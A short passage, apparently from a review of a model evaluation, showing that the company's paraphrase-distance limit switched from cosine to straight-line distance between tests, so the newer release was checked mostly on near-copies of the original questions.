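The appendix shows that 3,900 of 5,000 candidate rewordings qualified in the first test, but only 240 of the same 5,000 in the second. The limit should have admitted the same rewordings both times, because distance to the original doesn't depend on the release under test. A reviewer can recalculate the distance for one pair of texts from the appendix. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the cosine distance is 0.1, which is within the limit. The straight-line distance between the same two vectors, scaled to length 1, is √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45, which is outside it.

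The company had switched formulas between the tests. A straight-line distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.2²/2 = 0.02, a tenth of the old limit, so the new release was tested on little more than near-copies of the original questions. The new release may still be better, but the company has to run both releases on the same list of rewordings to find out.
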